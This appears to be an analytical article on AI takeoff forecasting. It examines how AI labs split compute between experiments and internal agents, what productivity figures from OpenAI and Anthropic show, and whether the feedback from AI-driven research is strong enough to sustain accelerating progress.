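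Small experiments are also less useful when an idea's value depends on scale. A small test may lead a laboratory to reject an idea that helps only in large runs. AI researchers could test ideas at several small sizes and look for gains that grow with scale, but they would have to assume that the trend continues well beyond their data.

### An estimate that leaves experiments out

Tadepalli's own estimate of $r$ for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He combined several measures of progress and weighted the falling cost of running a model most heavily, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

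His model treats research as many tasks that complement each other, and requires AI to improve in two ways. It has to need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips will support too few AI researchers. It also has to learn to do more of the tasks, or the ones left to people will limit progress. Using the growth of METR's time horizons, he estimates that AI is learning new tasks more than fast enough, with a return of 3.45 where 1 would be sufficient. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of his simulations. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, but he says this figure shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion.

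In this model, chips only run AI workers. Tadepalli acknowledges that it leaves out compute for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments turn out to be strong complements to labour, an explosion is less likely than in his simulations. He also models AI with better research taste than any human only as a gain in efficiency on existing tasks. This could make his result too pessimistic, since better taste can reduce the number of experiments needed.

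### Experiments on the researchers

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of past data will add little. They propose an experiment instead, in which researchers get randomly chosen compute budgets and each group is compared on how much it improves an algorithm. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the tendency of the best researchers to work where chips are plentiful. Whitfill and Wu also said they planned randomised trials to measure $\sigma$.

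A related proposal is to test how many algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, a shortage of chips would matter less. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better training data. If data accounts for most of it, they think a software intelligence explosion is less likely.

Such trials could show whether a tenfold cut in compute slows people by 40 per cent or by 80, but it would be harder to learn from them what happens when labour rises a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill point out that the law of research behind these forecasts came from economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and that it sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts almost instant progress, even though some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. They mention an alternative by Phil Trammell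 that limits how much extra researchers can speed up progress until the algorithms themselves improve, but it is harder to estimate from data.

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubted that new experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and thought it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing researchers' work, such as its difficulty in learning on the job. Such a study would help predict when a laboratory will have a million capable AI researchers, but not how much they could do without more chips. Testing how much they could do, at the scale that matters most, would take enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

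## How are chips and AI labour used inside the laboratories?

Laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments and only a small part for the training runs that produce released models. In 2026 they also began using a fast-growing share of it to run AI agents for their own researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much work these agents do, but it is much harder to tell how much that work has sped up AI progress.

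### Where the research compute goes

Josh You estimates that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. This estimate covers one company in one year, but later evidence is consistent with it. Cunningham and colleagues list similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and for two Chinese companies that recently listed their shares, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Epoch AI reports that both companies spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from what richer competitors have already tried.

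The other 90 per cent probably includes more than tests of new ideas. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. A forecaster who counts all of this compute as experiments will overestimate how many ideas a laboratory can test.

These ratios leave out the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research (including training) and running its products. In 2024, research had received the larger share. If final training runs still took a tenth of research compute in 2025, they used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's total compute, and other research used about 45 per cent.

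Research's share of OpenAI's compute may have been smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that OpenAI's total probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might add 25 per cent to the total. Because all of the added compute serves customers, research's share would fall from 50 to 40 per cent.

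For the other large American laboratories, the explorer estimates only total compute. These are the estimates for December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
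| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI (2026) estimates this from electricity capacity and spending, and acknowledges some guesswork. Its uncertainty intervals are widest for Google and Meta because both also use their chips for other purposes, such as recommending content.

Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, or 42 per cent of its total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The breakdown doesn't separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic has also said that the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week of July 2026 was about 6 per cent, or 12 per cent for research done by AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, these figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped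 safety and capability equally.

Laboratories can also move chips between projects quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of reinforcement learning chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

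This is some evidence against the AI Futures Model's assumption that laboratories divide compute in fixed percentages. But it doesn't show how much research OpenAI lost, since researchers may learn less from an experiment on a weaker model than from the one it replaced.

### One agent for every researcher

Researchers at the laboratories hardly used AI agents until recently. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it said that the share of research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) doesn't give the starting or final share, but the starting share was at most 1 per cent, because the final one can't exceed 100 per cent. Coding agents would have used 1 per cent of research compute after the increase if the share started at 0.01 per cent, and 10 per cent if it started at 0.1 per cent.

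The difference matters for takeoff because a laboratory that already uses a tenth of its research compute for AI labour can't repeat the hundredfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on this inference, but they assume it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

OpenAI also reported that its agents' token use had grown about 22-fold, apparently across the whole company. The share of research compute may have grown faster because researchers adopted agents faster than sales and marketing staff did, or because newer models use more compute per token.

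Two months later, OpenAI published figures for its research organisation alone. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens, $600 buys at most 20 million output tokens. Epoch's earlier count was 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day of human software work, so $600 would buy a day's work from 2.5 to 25 human-equivalent workers. The real number is lower because the text that agents read also costs money.

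OpenAI also measured the hours directly. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That is almost 25 hours, or about one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. This is an average, and Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly.

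Anthropic appears to run more agents per employee than OpenAI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. If that number held day and night, the agents worked the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10,000 people work at the leading laboratories. Even if Anthropic employed all of them, that would be nine agent shifts per employee each day, three times OpenAI's figure.

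The companies may count running agents differently, since some may include agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish. But Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that its agents weren't mostly waiting. Its monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds.

Even 90,000 agent-days is small compared with what the chips could supply. Epoch's median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers was for OpenAI in October 2025, when it had about as many chips as Anthropic had that December. If an agent-day is worth a human workday, Anthropic's internal agents therefore provided only about 1 per cent of the workdays its chips could have supplied. Customers and experiments need most of the chips, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because laboratories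 would have good reason to run many more agents if another agent were as useful as another researcher. Supervision, or a shortage of work that agents can do well, probably also limits internal AI labour.

### What the agents can do without help

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the kinds of work in AI research, from deciding what to study to reporting the results. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, researchers were using agents for every kind of work on the list, with especially large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. One team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems.

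High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents wrote. This is weak evidence about the agents' influence, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Agents' success rate rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would take. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so researchers couldn't rely on agents to finish half a day's work alone. The figure doesn't show how much time the agents saved, because an intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour-long rescue.

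The success rates may also be too high. OpenAI used an AI system to judge the results and left out sessions where the outcome was unclear. If agents fail more often in those sessions, the true success rate is lower.

OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out specific research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people can still choose the task and correct the system along the way.

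Anthropic measured how independently AI works in its AI research and development, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. In August 2026, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

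This is a very fast rise, but the index measures how Anthropic does its work, not how much it gets done. If Claude takes over a task but finishes it no sooner than a person would have, the index rises without research going any faster. The index can also rise because staff start doing more of the small jobs that agents are good at.

In tests, agents seem to do best when a computer can check the result. On OpenAI's internal tests, which are based on real AI research tasks, the average score rose from 41.7 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 57.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for writing kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, rose from 29 to 61 per cent. The score for training a small language model efficiently rose only from 2.7 to 9.7 per cent, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra did better, with 14.5 per cent.

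OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with autonomously making several improvements to how efficiently its models run. Such improvements free up chips, but the gains from some of them are limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. They also cite a model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which autonomous agents make the easy improvements and soon hit diminishing returns.

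Improving only one part of a system also has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls by 45 per cent, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. A further tenfold improvement in the same process raises overall efficiency by less than 10 per cent.

There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. If these decisions resemble those about which experiments to run, better judgement may matter more for takeoff than the amount of code that agents write.

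### Eight times the code

The most widely repeated figures on AI labour come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, and lines merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024.

Other measures of the same change give much smaller numbers:

| What was measured | Reported increase | Basis |
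|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic | about 8 times | Count of merged code |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff | about 4 times | Staff survey |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR survey |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | less than 2 times | Company's judgement, August 2026 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim of an eightfold increase in code.

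Some of the difference arises because lines of code are a poor measure of work. An AI may write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, and when code is easy to produce, people build things they would otherwise have skipped. The news site TokenFeed reports that Anthropic considers the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement. It also reports that the fourfold estimate came from a survey of 130 employees, and that Anthropic thinks the real gain is somewhat lower.

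Faster coding also leaves the rest of the job as slow as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts. This law, which comes from computer science, gives the total gain from speeding up one part of a process. If coding takes a fraction $p$ of the time and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

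$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

For an engineer who spends half the day coding, an eightfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's overall speed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. A gain that large would require AI to take over reviewing code as well as writing it, along with nearly everything else people now do.

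### From labour to progress

When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs experiments and progress also comes from larger training runs. To estimate roughly how much smaller, suppose the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey is right, so that the laboratory in effect has four times as much research labour.

If labour has a weight of one third in research, as Ho and Whitfill inferred from spending, four times the labour raises research effort by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. At best, algorithms then improve 1.6 times as fast. But algorithms provide only part of the growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year, while training compute grew four- to fivefold. Using 4.5 for the latter, effective compute grows faster by a factor of

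$$\frac{1.6\ln 3 + \ln 4.5}{\ln 3 + \ln 4.5} \approx 1.25$$

If each tenfold increase in effective compute keeps raising capability by the same amount, capability also grows about 25 per cent faster. On these assumptions, a laboratory could merge eight times as much code as before, and its staff could feel four times as productive, while its models improved only 25 per cent faster.

The METR estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward implied a considerably larger speed-up of about 1.7-fold. Labour may be worth more than its share of the cost suggests, for instance because agents catch bugs that would have ruined an expensive experiment. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right, but both estimates are consistent with Anthropic's judgement that its pace has less than doubled.

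OpenAI's count of experiments is equally hard to interpret. In August 2026, researchers who ran experiments were running more of them per person than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so agents may have caused it. But OpenAI had also acquired many more chips, which would have let researchers run more experiments even without agents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled during 2025 alone.

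OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate, and perhaps compute, will hold it back. A laboratory could therefore report steep growth in AI labour for years without a matching rise in the pace of research.

### Laboratories measuring themselves

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies whose work they describe. Both depend on investors who want to see progress, which gives them a reason to publish impressive numbers. But they have also published caveats that make the numbers less impressive, so there is little sign of deliberate exaggeration. The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the records or repeat the measurements.

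The companies also choose their own definitions. OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure, and its usage figures cover most but not all of its agents. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days, Anthropic's 30,000 agents and the percentage of research that Claude leads all measure AI labour, but nobody can convert one into another. Both companies have adopted parts of Epoch AI's system for classifying research work, which may eventually make their reports easier to compare.

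Staff surveys have a further weakness, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes this point about the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. A 2025 METR trial measured finished work instead of asking people how productive they felt, and found that AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced open-source programmers. Today's agents are far better, so that result is weak evidence of their effect. No laboratory has published a comparable trial of its own researchers with current models.

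METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered that progress could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates research. The share of work at AL5 could stay at zero during such an acceleration.

METR says in a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, that laboratories released a lot of useful data in six months but could release much more. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on, among other things, what laboratories spend on experiments and on inference for research, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. The best evidence would come from randomised trials like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed. These would be expensive, but laboratories could reduce the cost by varying the number of AI agents while keeping the number of people fixed.

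Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper method. A laboratory could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers would still be opinions, but about the trade-off between labour and chips, which none of the published productivity surveys covers.

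## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain acceleration?

Even if a laboratory's agents do a great deal of work, the acceleration could fade as soon as the laboratory stops adding chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues combine training compute, experimental compute and AI labour in one framework to calculate how much each new model would have to help with research for progress to keep speeding up by itself. They roughly estimate that AI doesn't yet help enough, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

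### One loop, three links

Suppose a laboratory finds a better algorithm. Its next model is more capable and does more research, which leads to further algorithms. As before, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $R$ is research effort, and $C$ now stands for the capability of the laboratory's AI. Each link in this chain has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities gives the chain's overall strength. If 1 per cent more $A$ brings 2 per cent more $C$, and 1 per cent more $C$ brings 0.3 per cent more $R$, then 1 per cent more $A$ brings 0.6 per cent more $R$.

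Progress accelerates if the growth rate $\dot A/A$ rises as $A$ rises. When $A$ goes up by 1 per cent, $\dot A$ therefore has to go up by more than 1 per cent. In the Jones law, $A$ affects $\dot A$ directly through the exponent $1-\beta$ and, through research effort, with strength $\lambda$. The condition is

$$(1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the effect of capability on research effort and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the effect of algorithms on capability. Subtracting $1-\beta$ from both sides and dividing by $\beta$ gives

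$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

because $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research, $r$. Staff, chips and training compute all stay fixed in this version.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of staff and experimental compute, weighted by spending. Both grew about threefold a year, so the weights hardly affect the result. The full measure also includes inference compute, but they leave it out because laboratories used little of it for research until recently.

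Capability $C$ is defined as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, where ECI is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point multiplies $C$ by $e$. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives an $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ of about 6.5, if better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute. At that rate, doubling effective compute adds $6.5 \ln 2$, or about 4.5, ECI points.

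With $r = 1$, the condition becomes $\varepsilon_{R,C} > 1/6.5$, or about 0.15. One more ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

The choice of index doesn't affect the test. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, and at the threshold rate, a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort. The points cancel out, so if $r$ is 1, a laboratory passes the test when each doubling of algorithmic efficiency gives it AI that more than doubles its research effort.

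### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so Cunningham and colleagues start from no benefit. For the end of the period they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

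$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 per cent per point. To pass the test over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold.

Even the 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and the survey measures how much faster people work, not how much research effort increases. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as in the earlier calculation from spending, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point. The survey also comes from the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may not be the right distance.

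On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose AI had made research 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last eight would be about 15 per cent per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticity to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

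### How fast are algorithms improving?

The threshold of 15 per cent depends on $r$, and so on an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024. Other estimates give very different thresholds, even if research effort still triples each year:

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Implied $r$ | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
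| 3-fold (pre-training, used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (including later training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, even 9 per cent per point would be enough.

The index's recent rise of about 14 points a year provides a check. At 6.5 points per unit of $\ln$(effective compute), it implies that effective compute has grown about 8.6-fold a year. The threshold is 26 per cent if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 1.9-fold, but 8 per cent if training compute didn't grow and algorithms account for the full 8.6-fold. The true threshold is probably between the two, which is why Cunningham and colleagues include training compute since 2024 in their list of data that laboratories could release.

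Dividing one growth rate by the other also gives the right $r$ only while algorithms improve at a steady rate. If progress is already speeding up, part of the effect of today's research effort appears as a rising growth rate, so the ratio is lower than the true $r$. The method therefore becomes less reliable when an acceleration begins. A sudden increase in research inference makes the underestimate worse, because research effort jumps before the resulting algorithms appear.

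### What laboratories pay for AI labour

Spending provides a second way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort. Let $K$ be the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and suppose their useful labour is $K C^{\gamma}$. Then $\gamma$ measures how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful as a better model. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, one more ECI point is as useful as running about 30 per cent more copies.

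Under certain conditions, the effect of extra AI labour on research effort equals $S_K$, the share of research spending that goes to inference. A laboratory that gets the most research for its money keeps buying inference until another dollar spent on it is worth as much as another dollar spent on salaries or experiments. An input with 10 per cent of the budget then has an elasticity of 0.1. So

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma\,S_K$$

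Cunningham and colleagues derive a $\gamma$ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from Villalobos and Atkinson's work on trading training compute for inference compute. Even at the upper end, a laboratory would have to spend at least 51 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers ($S_K$) to reach the threshold. At the lower end, it would have to spend 103 per cent, which is impossible.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows $S_K$, but it is almost certainly far lower than this. If internal agents used 10 per cent of research compute, and compute made up two thirds of research spending, $S_K$ would be about 7 per cent. One ECI point would then raise research effort by only 1 to 2 per cent, much less than the 9 per cent from the staff survey.

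The survey probably overstates the gain, and the spending figure may be too low because it rests on the assumption that laboratories already buy the right amount of inference. OpenAI presumably wasn't yet using the right amount when it raised the share of research compute going to its coding agents 100-fold in six months. The estimate of $\gamma$ also combines results from two studies of different tasks and models, and one of the studies predates reasoning models.

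This calculation lets the quality of AI labour improve but holds its quantity fixed. A laboratory can also find ways to run the same model with less compute, which lets it run more copies. If each gain in training efficiency came with an equal gain in running efficiency, inference would need only about a third to a half of research spending, by the same arithmetic.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a separate loop, in which AI improves inference algorithms, giving the laboratory more AI labour to improve training algorithms. This loop's strength adds to that of the main one, so it could take a laboratory over the threshold for sustained acceleration. But the loop works only if additional AI labour keeps producing results, and METR's experiments on NanoGPT, a small open language model, suggest that the added labour doesn't yet do so.

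In those experiments, agents tried to make NanoGPT train faster. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their progress slowed much less quickly. The agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, so results could be much better on other tasks or with newer agents. But if the pattern holds in real research, a laboratory couldn't get much more progress just by running many more agents.

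### Adding the money that AI earns

So far the supply of chips has stayed fixed. Let $Y$ be the income that pays for chips and data, which can mean either a country's GDP or one company's budget. Cunningham and colleagues then get a longer condition:

$$r\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\right) \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\left(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}\right)}{\beta} \;>\; 1$$

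The leading term is the research loop again. In the middle term, better AI raises income, which buys training compute $T$ and data $D$, and these make the next model more capable without any new algorithm. In the last term, the income buys experimental compute $E$ and inference compute $K$. These speed up research, and the resulting algorithms make the next model more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated this condition, but the data they list allow a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better AI caused all of that growth while the index rose by 14 points a year, each point raised revenue by about 8 per cent. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a strength of 0.5 for the loop through training compute. If $r$ is 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the loop through experiments and inference has a strength of 0.3.

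| Loop | Generous assumptions | Cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Research, with chips fixed | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Income that buys training compute | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Income that buys experiments and inference | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Total | about 1.4 | about 0.6 |

The generous column uses the full fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey, with all revenue growth attributed to better AI. The cautious column uses a weight of one third for labour, with half of the revenue growth attributed to better AI. Neither includes data. The total is above 1 in the generous column and below 1 in the cautious one, so we can't tell from the available numbers whether the combined feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. In both columns, more than half of the total comes from the two loops that run through income.

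Even the generous total wouldn't show that takeoff will soon be fast. The formula assumes that a company whose income doubles can add chips twice as fast, and it leaves out rising chip prices and the time it takes to build data centres. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition. Because the economic loops are slower, Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the research loop.

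If $Y$ means GDP, the economic loops are very weak at present. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the expected gain is 0.02 per cent per point, and the loop through training compute has a strength of about 0.001. The money for more chips is coming from AI companies' own growth and from investors, with very little coming from growth in the wider economy.

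That could change once AI does much more of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for growth to accelerate across any number of connected sectors. The condition is based on a table of how strongly progress in each sector speeds up progress in every other. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number calculated from its entries, exceeds 1. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This result is compatible with the 9 per cent estimate, which describes a period when people still directed nearly all research, whereas the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated.

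### A threshold with no sudden jump

Mikhail Burtsev reaches nearly the same test in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using methods from the study of stability:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones when $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is above 1, and its effects fade when it is below 1. If research follows the Jones law, $\sigma$ is $\beta$ and $\chi a$ is $\lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$, so $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ equals the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Their figure of 9 per cent per point corresponds to an $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ of about 0.56.

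Burtsev also accounts for the delay $\tau$ between an improvement and its effect on later research. The extra progress from an improvement can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ in each period of length $\tau$, however many chips and people a laboratory adds. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is 1.5 and the delay is six months, that progress grows at most 1.5-fold every six months. Only a shorter delay or stronger feedback can raise this limit.

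His simulations vary the feedback and keep everything else the same. AGI is halfway from today's AI to the limit of the current approach, superintelligence is four fifths of the way, and progress without feedback would reach AGI in 24 years. The column for the highest $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ follows from his equations:

| Strength of feedback, $a$ | Highest $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
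|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these values of $a$ to illustrate different cases and had no data to estimate them, so the dates aren't forecasts, and the pattern across cases is more useful. With $a = 3$, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ barely exceeds 1 and drops back below it well before AGI, yet takeoff from AGI to superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12. Even feedback far below 1 shortens takeoff by 19 years. Takeoff speed doesn't change abruptly at 1, so a forecaster who only asks whether the feedback has crossed that threshold could miss most of its effect.

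Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ of 0.7, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools or new hires. Their combined $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is then 1.1. Testing whether one more ECI point makes Anthropic's own research 15 per cent more productive would miss this effect, because it leaves out how Anthropic's improvements help OpenAI and how OpenAI's then help Anthropic.

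### Better at research, but at little else

The calibration also treats capability as a single quantity. AI might get very good at research whose results a computer can check, such as making a training run faster, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms and is all the research loop needs, from broad capability, which matters to the rest of the economy.

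For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for how the benefit changes as algorithms advance:

$$\underbrace{(1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A}}_{\text{algorithms accelerate if this exceeds 1}} \;+\; \frac{d\ln \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\ln A} \;>\; 1$$

where $C_1$ is narrow capability and $C_2$ is broad capability. Suppose the left-hand part is 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating. If each 1 per cent rise in $A$ reduces the effect of algorithms on broad capability by 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.9. Research benchmarks would then show an explosion while AI's ability to run a business or a hospital ward improved no faster than before.

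Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would shorten takeoff if the forecaster measures takeoff in AI research, but much less if the measure covers all cognitive work. The acceleration might still spread, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

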